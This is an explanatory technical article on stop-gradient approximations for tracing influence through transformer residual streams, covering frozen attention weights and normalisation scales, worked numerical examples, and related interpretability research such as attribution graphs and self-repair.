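# Stop-gradient approximations for tracing influence through transformer residual streams

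## Residual streams, Jacobians and the stop-gradient operation

A stop-gradient approximation measures how strongly one part of a neural network influences another while holding some of the network's internal quantities constant. It is used mostly on transformers, the architecture behind current large language models, by researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps one vector for each token position, and revises those vectors layer by layer. It then uses the vector at the final position to predict the next token. If a model completes a sentence correctly because of a name forty tokens back, information must have moved from the name's position to the final one. The approximation describes that transfer with a matrix.

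The best-known use of the stop-gradient operation is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps behind one output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic built these graphs for language models in *Circuit Tracing*. The edges are linear, so the contributions to any node add up, but the graph omits any influence that passes through the quantities treated as constants.

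### A transformer layer by layer

The vector at each position is the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table, and every later component adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, therefore treat it as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector may have a few hundred dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

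Write $x^{\ell}_t$ for the residual stream at position $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$. Each layer makes two additions, first from attention and then from a feed-forward layer, or MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, set the computation out in this form. With the normalisation step $N$ written in, and constant bias terms left out, it reads:

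$$\tilde{x}^{\ell}_t = x^{\ell}_t + \sum_{h} \sum_{s \le t} A^{\ell,h}_{t,s}\, W^{\ell,h}_{OV}\, N(x^{\ell}_s)$$

$$x^{\ell+1}_t = \tilde{x}^{\ell}_t + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}\big(N(\tilde{x}^{\ell}_t)\big)$$

Such a model is "pre-norm" because $N$ acts on what a component receives and leaves the stream itself alone. (Some models, the Pythia family among them, run attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel, so both receive $x^{\ell}_t$.)

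The first line contains the only sum over positions. The index $h$ runs over attention heads, which work side by side, and $s$ runs over the source positions up to and including $t$, since a language model may not use tokens that come later. Each head does two separable jobs. The QK circuit, made of the query and key matrices, produces the attention weights:

$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{(W_Q N(x_t)) \cdot (W_K N(x_s))}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

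Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The attention weights determine how much position $t$ takes from each source. The OV circuit, the product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ of the output and value matrices, determines what position $t$ receives from each source. Each head has one such matrix, which is the same for every prompt and has low rank because the head dimension is small, typically 64 or 128.

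Everything in the layer except the attention heads acts on one position at a time, so without the heads no position could affect any other. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which can learn only what tends to follow the current token, as "Obama" tends to follow "Barack".

Normalisation keeps the vectors at a workable size. RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common kinds, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. LayerNorm subtracts the mean first. The divisor, called the normalisation scale, depends on the vector it divides, so the operation is nonlinear.

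The feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear activation function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Many recent models use a gated version, which computes two linear maps of the input, applies the nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the two results entry by entry, so that the nonlinear factor gates the linear one.

A pre-norm transformer has three sources of nonlinearity: the attention weights, the normalisation scales and the feed-forward activations. The remaining operations are additions and multiplications by fixed matrices.

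### The Jacobian between two positions

Suppose someone nudges the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $s$, and wants to know what happens to it at a later layer $\ell'$ and position $t$. For a small enough nudge the answer is linear, and the matrix that gives it is the Jacobian:

$$J_{(\ell,s)\to(\ell',t)} = \frac{\partial x^{\ell'}_t}{\partial x^{\ell}_s}$$

With no stop-gradients, this matrix is the ordinary Jacobian. If coordinate $j$ of the earlier vector increases by a small amount $\varepsilon$, all other vectors at layer $\ell$ stay fixed, and the subsequent layers are recomputed, then coordinate $i$ of the later vector changes by about $\varepsilon$ times the entry in row $i$ and column $j$. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the same matrix, computed to the final layer, as the first-order causal effect of an activation on the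 model's outputs.

Some of the Jacobian's structure follows from the layer equations. If $t$ comes before $s$, the matrix is zero. If $t = s$, it is the identity matrix plus the contributions of the layers in between. The identity term appears because the residual stream carries the old vector forward unchanged. If $t$ comes after $s$, every contribution passes through at least one attention head. Contributions may also pass through other positions, and the Jacobian includes these indirect paths as well as the direct ones.

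*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) studies Llama 3.2 3B, whose vectors have 3,072 entries, so the Jacobian for each pair of positions has about 9.4 million entries. Few of these mean anything individually because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers usually pick a direction $v$ that some component writes at the source and a direction $w$ that another component responds to at the target, and compute the single number $w^{\top} J v$. This takes little compute with automatic differentiation. One backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the inputs, gives $w^{\top} J$ for all source positions at once without writing out $J$.

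### What the ordinary Jacobian mixes together

The ordinary Jacobian correctly describes the effect of a very small change, but it combines several effects that someone studying how the model moved information on a particular prompt would want to separate.

A nudge at position $s$ changes the content that a head copies to $t$. It also changes the key at $s$, and with it the attention weights. Because softmax weights sum to one, a larger weight on $s$ means smaller weights on other positions, so the Jacobian from $s$ to $t$ includes changes in how much $t$ receives from positions that were not nudged. The nudge also changes the length of the vector at $s$, and therefore the normalisation scale, which rescales everything that a later component receives from that position. The ordinary Jacobian adds all these effects into one matrix, so they cannot be told apart from the matrix alone.

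There is a second difficulty, and a one-line function is enough to show it. Take $f(x) = x \cdot x$ at $x = 3$, and think of the first factor as an attention weight and the second as the content that the weight multiplies. The output is 9. The derivative is 6, and 6 times the input is 18, twice the output. The product rule has counted the input once for each factor in which it appears. Now hold the first factor at its value of 3. The derivative becomes 3, and 3 times the input is 9, as it should be for anyone who wants to divide the output into contributions. (The frozen derivative pays for this elsewhere: move $x$ to 3.1 and the output rises by 0.61, where the ordinary derivative predicts 0.6 and the frozen one 0.3.)

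Real models show the same mismatch as the toy. Golden gave versions of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" and computed the ordinary Jacobian of the predicted output vector with respect to each input embedding. He then multiplied each Jacobian by its embedding and added up the results. The sum did not match the model's output vector, so an attribution built this way would divide up the wrong total.

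### The stop-gradient operation

The stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}$, is the tool for holding a factor constant. Its definition has two halves, one for each direction of computation:

$$\mathrm{sg}(x) = x \ \text{ in the forward pass}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{sg}(x)}{\partial x} = 0 \ \text{ in the backward pass}$$

No ordinary function satisfies both halves, since a function that returns its input has derivative one. The stop-gradient is an instruction to the differentiation software. In PyTorch, the library that most of this research uses, the instruction is `detach()`, and freezing the scale in RMSNorm takes two lines:

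```python
scale = x.pow(2).mean(-1, keepdim=True).sqrt()
y = x / scale.detach()   # same y, but no gradient through scale
```

The model's output stays exactly as it was. The backward pass still goes through `x` in the numerator and treats the denominator as a number that happened to be there. (The code leaves out the learned constants, and the tiny number that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.)

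A Jacobian computed this way is a frozen Jacobian. It is the exact derivative of a modified model, in which the chosen quantities are fixed at the values they took on a particular prompt, and not of the original model. How well the modified model approximates the original is an empirical question that depends on which quantities the researcher froze and how far the input moves from that prompt.

### From frozen attention patterns to a frozen Jacobian

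The idea predates the notation. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. They proposed a thought experiment in which one runs the model twice. The first run records every head's attention pattern, which is its full table of attention weights. The second run reuses those patterns instead of computing new ones, which makes the logits, the model's output scores, a linear function of the input tokens. One can then explain what the heads move given their patterns separately from explaining the patterns themselves. Elhage and colleagues also folded most of layer normalisation into the neighbouring weight matrices and treated the remaining scale as a variable factor on each path through the model.

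The paper's analysis stopped at the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. According to the paper, the activation function in these layers prevents linearising through them as one can through attention.

Two 2024 papers replaced feed-forward layers with transcoders, sparse networks trained to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Dunefsky and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, and Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did it in GPT-2 small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. With attention scores held fixed, the direct effect of one active transcoder feature on another becomes linear. Dunefsky and colleagues also treated LayerNorm as multiplication by a constant, which they estimated from the lengths of the vector before and after it. They acknowledged that, because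 the attention scores are fixed, the method cannot show how features help to determine where a head attends. Ge and colleagues addressed this in a second step by attributing the important heads' attention scores to pairs of earlier features.

Dunefsky and colleagues traced influence by carrying a vector backwards through the model one component at a time. In March 2025 Ameisen and colleagues expressed this calculation more compactly with a Jacobian of the original model, placing stop-gradients on the feed-forward outputs, the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators. They computed it with an ordinary backward pass. They calculated each edge weight in their attribution graph by multiplying this Jacobian by the direction the source feature writes, the direction the target feature responds to, and the source feature's activation. They credit Elhage and colleagues with freezing attention,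 and name Dunefsky and Ge as the closest earlier work.

The definition is still in use. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use it to trace planning in Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and note that its direct effects are exact only given the model's attention patterns and normalisation denominators. The software library *CLT-Forge* (2026) implements it, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the same kind of Jacobian for its attribution graphs.

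### The components that can be frozen

A researcher can freeze three components: attention weights, normalisation scales and feed-forward layers. The first two each have one natural choice of what to hold constant, but feed-forward layers can be frozen in two ways that give different Jacobians.

| Component | Held constant | Still carries gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The attention weights | The content that heads copy, through the OV circuit |
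| Normalisation | The scale in the denominator | The vector in the numerator |
| Feed-forward layer, output cut | The layer's whole output | Nothing inside the layer; the residual stream passes around it |
| Feed-forward layer, gate frozen | The nonlinear factor | The linear factor that it multiplies |

Ameisen and colleagues stop the gradient at the output of the feed-forward layers. Their transcoder features already describe what those layers do, so letting gradients through the layers as well would count the same influence twice. Golden instead freezes the gate, because he wants a linear map from the input embeddings to the output without transcoders, which requires a gradient path through every layer.

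Papers do not always make clear which treatment they use. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists ReLUs among the nonlinearities that it freezes, which could mean either applying a stop-gradient to their outputs or fixing which units are on and which are off. The first blocks the path completely. The second leaves the gradient unchanged, because a ReLU passes positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, so it is already linear once the on and off units are fixed.

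## Holding attention weights fixed

Freezing a head's attention weights keeps the effect of changing what the head copies, but discards the effect of changing where it attends. The discarded effect can be written out exactly. It is negligible on some prompts and larger than the remaining effect on others.

### The derivative of one head

Take a single head and drop the layer and head indices. Let $x_u$ be the vector at position $u$ after normalisation, so that attention is the only nonlinearity in play. The head's output at target position $t$ is a weighted average of values:

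$$o_t = \sum_{u \le t} a_{tu}\, v_u, \qquad v_u = W_{OV}\, x_u$$

As before, the weights $a_{tu}$ are the softmax of the scores $z_{tu} = q_t \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d_k}$, with query $q_t = W_Q x_t$ and key $k_u = W_K x_u$. (Many current models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The rotation is a fixed matrix and does not change the form of what follows.)

A source vector $x_s$ affects $o_t$ through its value and through the weights, so the product rule gives two pieces:

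$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial x_s} = a_{ts} W_{OV} + \sum_u v_u \frac{\partial a_{tu}}{\partial x_s}$$

The derivative of softmax turns changes in weights into changes in scores. As *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) sets out, a weight responds to its own score at the rate $a_{tu}(1 - a_{tu})$ and to the score of another position $w$ at the rate $-a_{tu}a_{tw}$. Substituting these rates and collecting the terms for each score gives

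$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial x_s} = \underbrace{a_{ts} W_{OV}}_{\text{value term}} + \underbrace{\sum_u a_{tu}\,(v_u - o_t)\,\frac{\partial z_{tu}}{\partial x_s}}_{\text{score term}}$$

The factor $v_u - o_t$ appears because the weights always sum to one. Raising the score of position $u$ takes weight from all the others, which moves the output from its current average $o_t$ towards $v_u$.

A stop-gradient on the attention weights keeps the value term and sets the score term to zero. Other papers make the same split under different names. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) calls the two parts the value pathway and the score pathway, and adds the identity matrix for the residual connection when source and target are the same. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) calls them the value path and the weight path, and divides the weight path by whether the change enters through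 the query or the key.

That further division matters because the score term looks quite different in the two cases. If $s$ comes before $t$, the source vector supplies a key but not the query, so only one score in the row moves. The sum shrinks to a single product, which Liu, Wu and Du (2026), in *AlphaToken*, also derive:

$$\frac{a_{ts}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,(v_s - o_t)\,q_t^{\top} W_K$$

If $s = t$, the vector supplies the query, and every score in the row can move at once. (It also supplies the key for position $t$ itself, which adds a copy of the product above with $s = t$.) Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, show that the query's share can be written with a covariance matrix. In the present notation it is

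$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W_{OV}\, C_t\, W_K^{\top} W_Q, \qquad C_t = \sum_u a_{tu}(x_u - \bar{x}_t)(x_u - \bar{x}_t)^{\top}$$

where $\bar{x}_t$ is the attention-weighted mean of the vectors. The matrix $C_t$ measures how much the attended vectors differ from one another.

Unlike the key's share, the query's share does not have $a_{tt}$ as a factor. If a head at position $t$ attends almost entirely to earlier tokens, the value term for its own position is close to zero, but a change in $x_t$ can still change which tokens the head attends to. When it does, freezing the attention weights discards nearly all of the head's response. An earlier position $s$ cannot affect the query at $t$ within a single layer, but it can over several layers, because one head can move information from $s$ to $t$ and a later head at $t$ can use it to form a query. The frozen Jacobian from $s$ to $t$ also omits this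 path.

### A two-source example

Suppose a head attends to two sources with weights of 0.5 each, and their values are the numbers 1 and 3. The output is 2. A change at source 1 then raises its value by 0.1 and its score by 0.2.

With the weights frozen, the predicted change is half of 0.1, or +0.05. The score term contributes $0.5 \times (1 - 2) \times 0.2 = -0.1$, so the full first-order prediction is $-0.05$. Recomputing the softmax gives the exact answer. The weight on source 1 rises to about 0.550, and the output falls by about 0.045, to $0.550 \times 1.1 + 0.450 \times 3 \approx 1.955$.

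Freezing the attention weights gives the derivative the wrong sign. The change increased source 1's value, but it also moved attention towards source 1, whose value is still well below the average. The frozen derivative includes only the increase in the value.

The same change has different consequences when the head starts with other weights:

| Weight on source 1 | Output before | Frozen prediction | Full first-order prediction | Exact change |
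|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | +0.050 | −0.050 | −0.045 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | +0.099 | +0.095 | +0.096 |
| 0.01 | 2.98 | +0.001 | −0.003 | −0.003 |

At an attention weight of 0.99, the frozen prediction is accurate to within about 4%. At 0.01, it again has the wrong sign, but the absolute error is only 0.004.

### When the score term is small

Each part of the score term is the product of an attention weight, the difference between a value and the average value, and the sensitivity of a score, so a part is small when any of these factors is small enough.

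For a source before the target, the score depends on $x_s$ only through its component along one direction in the residual stream, given by the row vector $q_t^{\top} W_K$. The score is linear in $x_s$ when the query is held fixed, so a change of any size at right angles to that direction leaves the score unchanged, and the frozen prediction is exact for that head. In a model whose vectors have 3,072 entries, 3,071 independent directions have this property for any one head and target. However, the sensitive direction depends on the query and the head, so a change that leaves one head's attention unchanged may shift another's. Training can also favor writing information in directions that some later head uses for its keys.

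Freezing the attention weights is also safe when the values at the attended positions are nearly equal, because moving weight between them barely changes the average. Do and Thai show that the number of independent output directions the query's share can affect is at most the number of dimensions along which the attended vectors differ, and that this share vanishes if the vectors are identical. Freezing can be safe even when the vectors differ, since only their differences after multiplication by $W_{OV}$ reach the output, and a particular head may not copy many of the ways in which two tokens differ.

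Finally, the softmax may be nearly saturated, with almost all the weight on one position. The output is then close to that position's value, so $v_u - o_t$ is close to zero for that position, and $a_{tu}$ is close to zero for all the others. In the example, the sensitivity $a(1-a)$ falls from 0.25 when the weights are equal to 0.0099 when one of them is 0.99. *Self-Adjust Softmax* treats these flat regions as a problem for training, because gradients through them vanish. They are helpful when attention is frozen, because the discarded gradient is already near zero.

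Liu and colleagues rely on saturation to justify an approximation in language-model training. Their method estimates how useful each token in a training response is, including its effect on later tokens through attention, and masks the least useful tokens. To keep the calculation cheap they retain the value term and drop the score term. They prove that the size of the dropped matrix is at most

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{d_k}}\; a_{ts}\,\lVert v_s - o_t \rVert$$

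and point out that this bound approaches zero as the attention weight approaches either 0 or 1.

The bound is correct, but the relative error need not shrink as the weight approaches 0, because the value term has the same factor $a_{ts}$ and vanishes too. This happened in the last row of the table. An error of 0.004 on a source with almost no influence is harmless if a researcher wants to know which sources matter most, but it can reverse the answer if they want to know whether a weakly attended source pushes the output up or down.

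The factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ also doesn't show that the score term is small in models with large heads. The constant $C$ contains the length of the longest query vector, which grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d_k}$ if the entries stay about the same size, and this cancels the division. Liu and colleagues have evidence that the value term is useful for their purpose. When they fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B without the estimated effects on later tokens, the average of its coding and general-ability scores fell from 56.21 to 54.72. But that comparison removes the value term's contribution altogether, so it doesn't measure how much the score term would have added.

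Do and Thai looked for cases where the score term matters a great deal. They asked whether a small change to a vector could shrink as it passed through an attention layer with frozen weights, but grow when the weights could change in response. To find the directions in which this happens, they derived a matrix whose eigenvalues show whether any exist and whose eigenvectors supply them. At one point in layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium, they found a 47-dimensional subspace in which every direction behaves this way. When they made small changes to the running model, the results matched the predictions in every direction they tested.

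They found further examples in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. Changes to the query alone accounted for most of the reversals they sampled, which suggests that the largest errors from freezing attention weights may concern a position's effect on itself. In some directions, reversing the shrinkage required changes to both the query and the key.

These results establish that reversals exist in real models, but they give little evidence about how common reversals are. The comparison across models used two prompts for each, and a random search at the GPT-2 Medium location found no reversal among the directions tried. A direction chosen by an eigenvalue calculation is close to a worst case. The derivative alone cannot show whether the directions that a model uses to carry information resemble the random ones or the chosen ones.

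### Why saturation protects only small changes

A derivative gives the slope of the softmax at one point, and a saturated softmax is flat only near that point. In the earlier example of a head with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 and values of 1 and 3, the score of source 1 exceeds that of source 2 by the natural logarithm of 99, or about 4.6. We now raise the score of source 2 and keep both values fixed.

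| Increase in source 2's score | Resulting weight on source 2 | Frozen prediction | Full first-order prediction | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.012 | 0 | +0.004 | +0.004 |
| 4.6 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.09 | +0.98 |
| 9.2 | 0.99 | 0 | +0.18 | +1.96 |

A small increase hardly matters because the attention is saturated. An increase of 4.6 gives the two sources equal weight, and an increase of 9.2 swaps their original weights, so the head copies almost entirely from source 2. The frozen prediction misses this change completely. The ordinary derivative is hardly better, because it extends the flat slope at the starting point into a region where the curve is steep. Restoring the score term therefore does not fix the approximation for large changes.

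The distinction matters because many of the changes researchers care about are large. Replacing one name in a prompt with another, or switching off a feature, may change a key or query enough that a head attends to a different token. Ameisen and colleagues held attention patterns at their original values when they perturbed features to check their attribution graphs, so their results could not show such a shift.

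### What freezing makes possible

Holding attention weights fixed causes these errors, but it also makes each head a fixed linear map between positions. Source $s$ contributes $a_{ts} W_{OV} x_s$ to the head's output at target $t$, and these contributions sum exactly to that output. In the first example, the two sources contribute 0.5 and 1.5 to an output of 2.

The ordinary derivative overcounts, as it did for $x \cdot x$. Each score has one factor from the query and one from the key, so multiplying the derivative by each input vector and adding the results gives

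$$\sum_s \frac{\partial o_t}{\partial x_s}\, x_s = o_t + 2\sum_u a_{tu}\,(v_u - o_t)\, z_{tu}$$

The extra sum is zero if all the scores are equal and generally nonzero otherwise. For the head with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, it is about −0.18, so the ordinary derivative would distribute a total of 0.84 when the actual output is 1.02. This happens even though saturation makes the two derivatives give similar predictions for the small change at source 1 considered earlier.

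Linear maps can also be followed through layers. Suppose a head in one layer copies from position $s$ to position $u$ with weight 0.8, and a head in the next layer copies from $u$ to $t$ with weight 0.5. With normalisation scales also held fixed and the feed-forward layers set aside, the contribution along this path is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times W_{OV}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, x_s$$

apart from the constant scales. The attention weights multiply to give 0.4, the strength of the route on this prompt. The two matrices determine what survives the journey. Other routes from $s$ to $t$ contribute their own products, and one can add them without worrying that one route changes the strength of another. Ameisen and colleagues compute the weight of an edge in an attribution graph as a sum over all such paths through OV circuits and residual connections.

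One of their examples also shows what the sum leaves out. They gave an 18-layer model the start of an invented acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In the graph, the three letters trace back to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", while "National" has almost no influence on the answer. The researchers suspect that "National" contributes mainly by affecting where heads attend. Leaving out effects on attention is more serious for induction, in which a model continues a sequence it has seen earlier in the prompt, because induction depends largely on finding the right position to copy from.

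## Holding normalisation scales fixed

A head with frozen attention weights still does not respond linearly to the residual stream, because the normalisation scale varies with the vector it divides. For small changes, freezing the scale causes an error only along the direction of that vector. A large change can alter the scale enough to affect everything a component reads.

### RMSNorm and LayerNorm

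Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced RMSNorm as a simpler replacement for LayerNorm. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, the two operations are

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x - \mu \mathbf{1}}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries and $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. The formulas omit the learned constants, which one can fold into the next layer's weights and biases, and the small stabilising constant in the denominator.

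Doubling $x$ also doubles $r$, so the output of RMSNorm stays the same. The output depends only on the direction of $x$, not its length.

### The derivative of RMSNorm

Since $r^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2/d$, the derivative of the scale is $\partial r/\partial x = x^{\top}/(d\,r)$. The quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial (x/r)}{\partial x} = \frac{I}{r} - \frac{x}{r^2}\cdot\frac{x^{\top}}{d\,r} = \frac{1}{r}\left(I - \frac{x x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right)$$

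Zhang and Sennrich derived a matrix of the same form in their analysis of weight gradients. Freezing $r$ removes the second term, so the Jacobian is $I/r$.

The matrix in brackets removes the component of a change along $x$ and keeps the component orthogonal to it. The two Jacobians therefore agree on any change orthogonal to $x$. For a change along $x$, the frozen Jacobian predicts a proportional change in the output, whereas the true response is zero. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) show this more directly by noting that the output is the same for $\alpha x$ at every positive $\alpha$, so its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ must be zero.

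Take $x = (3, 4)$. Its length is 5, so $r = 5/\sqrt{2} \approx 3.54$, and the normalised vector is about $(0.849, 1.131)$.

| Change to $x$ | Frozen prediction | Ordinary first-order prediction | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.3, 0.4)$ | $(+0.085, +0.113)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| $(0.4, -0.3)$ | $(+0.113, -0.085)$ | $(+0.113, -0.085)$ | $(+0.108, -0.090)$ |

The first change makes the vector 10% longer without turning it, so the frozen output grows by 10% while the true output stays the same. The second change is at right angles to $x$, so the two predictions are the same. Both are slightly off because first-order predictions ignore the small increase in the vector's length, to 5.02.

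### What LayerNorm adds

LayerNorm's extra step needs no stop-gradient. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the fixed matrix $P = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}/d$, which, as Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) explain in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, removes the component of $x$ along the uniform vector. Write $x_c = Px$ for the centred vector. The ordinary Jacobian is

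$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(P - \frac{x_c x_c^{\top}}{\lVert x_c\rVert^2}\right)$$

and the frozen one is $P/\sigma$. Both correctly give no response when every entry rises by the same amount. They disagree only along $x_c$.

Detaching the mean as well as the standard deviation gives the matrix $I/\sigma$ instead. Multiplying this matrix by $x$ gives $x/\sigma$, which still contains the mean that LayerNorm removes, so the contributions no longer add up to the output.

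Restoring the small constant $\varepsilon$ changes little. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) includes it in the LayerNorm Jacobian, and the response along $x_c$ is then a fraction $\varepsilon/(s+\varepsilon)$ of the frozen response, where $s$ is the variance of the entries. With $s = 1$ and a typical $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-5}$, this fraction is about 0.001%.

### Contributions and responses

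The frozen Jacobian gives the wrong response to changes along $x$, but the same error makes it useful for dividing up an output. If the residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs $c_1 + c_2 + \dots$, the normalised vector is exactly $c_1/r + c_2/r + \dots$. The ordinary Jacobian can't divide the output this way because its product with $x$ is zero, so the shares it assigns to the contributions sum to zero. This mismatch is much larger than the one for softmax in the previous section.

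Whether the error in the response matters depends on what reads the normalised vector. Suppose a later component responds to a direction $w$, so that it currently reads $w^{\top}x/r$. For a small change $\delta$, the term that freezing discards is

$$-\,\frac{w^{\top}x}{r}\cdot\frac{x^{\top}\delta}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

The second factor is the fractional increase in the vector's length. If $\delta$ makes the vector 1% longer, every existing reading falls by 1%, a change the frozen Jacobian does not include. The resulting error is negligible when a component's reading was near zero and grows with the strength of its existing response.

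A random direction in a space of 3,072 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given vector, so a small random change barely alters that vector's length. However, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) points out that the outputs of trained components are often correlated with one another, and therefore with their sum. Removing such an output shortens the residual stream vector.

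### Large additions and the growth of the stream

A large added vector $v$ raises $r$ and shrinks every contribution that was already there. The frozen model adds $v/r$ and leaves the others as they were. How much they really shrink depends on the length and direction of $v$:

| Length of $v$ relative to $x$ | Shrinkage if $v$ is orthogonal to $x$ | Shrinkage if $v$ points along $x$ |
|---|---|---|
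| 0.1 | 0.5% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 33% |
| 1 | 29% | 50% |
| 3 | 68% | 75% |

Suppose a component reads 2.0, and someone adds an orthogonal vector as long as $x$ that would contribute 1.0 at the old scale. Holding the scale fixed predicts a reading of 3.0. The true reading is $3.0/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.1$, so the actual increase is about an eighth of the predicted one. The ordinary Jacobian makes the same error, because adding an orthogonal vector changes the length only at second order, so the scale has to be recomputed to get the right answer. An attribution graph can therefore overstate the size of a real influence.

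The same addition matters less where the stream is already long, and in many models the stream gets longer with depth. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) reports that the stream's norm grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT-2 XL, or nearly fivefold in total. Adding an orthogonal vector as long as the stream at layer 5 would shrink the other contributions by 29% at that layer, but by only about 2% at layer 41.

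Their preferred explanation is that normalisation makes old information hard to delete. A layer receives only the normalised stream, so its input does not determine how large a vector it must write to cancel one already present. It is easier to write new information as a slightly longer vector, which makes the old information relatively smaller. They found some support in the weights of GPT-2 XL, where the size of the OV matrices grows at about the same rate as the attention outputs. However, the stream gets shorter in parts of some models from the research group EleutherAI.

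This fading still appears when the scales are frozen. An early contribution that the stream carries forward unchanged is divided by a larger recorded $r$ at each later layer, so the frozen Jacobian correctly gives it less weight. However, the frozen Jacobian omits how the scales would change if the contribution changed.

### Self-repair through the final scale

Researchers often test a component's importance by ablation, which means replacing its output with zero, an average, or its output on unrelated text. The effect is frequently smaller than the component's direct contribution to the answer would suggest, a phenomenon called self-repair. Part of it comes from later components that change their behaviour, but Rushing and Nanda traced another part to the final normalisation, which contributes even when no component changes its behaviour.

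Consider an attention head in the last layer of a model where nothing except the final normalisation comes after it. Let $r$ and $r'$ be the scales before and after the ablation, and let $\Delta D$ be the change in the head's direct contribution, measured at the old scale. The correct token's logit changes by

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{r}{r'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{r}{r'}\,\Delta D$$

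The frozen model predicts $\Delta D$ alone. If the head contributed 0.5 to a logit of 10, and removing it shortens the stream so that $r/r' = 1.02$, the first term is $+0.2$ and the second is $-0.51$. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's contribution because it multiplies the whole logit.

To test whether scales fall, Rushing and Nanda ablated one head of Pythia-160M over a million tokens and kept the 2% of tokens where the head's direct contribution was largest. The final scale fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. For another head in the same layer, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had contributed positively to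 it.

Across several models, they estimated that the change in scale offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. The figure is rough. It covers only the top 2% of tokens for each head, and they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 because the raw ratios were too extreme to average. (The paper also describes the 30% as a share of the self-repair, but the calculation divides by the direct effect.)

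One recommendation is to avoid zero ablation, or else to freeze the normalisation scale during the ablation. Freezing the scale removes the self-repair caused by recomputing it and brings the result closer to a frozen Jacobian's prediction. It also makes the experiment a weaker test of that prediction, because the unmodified model would have recomputed the scale.

### Models without LayerNorm

Another way to measure what the scales do is to remove them. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did this for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, set to its average over many tokens. What remains of the operation is linear and treats every token alike. (A frozen scale, by contrast, is a constant for one position on one prompt.)

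Replacing every LayerNorm at once ruined the models, so Baroni and colleagues removed them one at a time while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They started with the normalisation before each feed-forward layer, then removed it from the query-key path and the value path of attention, and finally from the output. During training, they also penalised differences between the standard deviations of the residual streams at different positions. As a control, they fine-tuned copies of the models for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place.

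The table gives the loss on held-out OpenWebText, which is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token.

| Model | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

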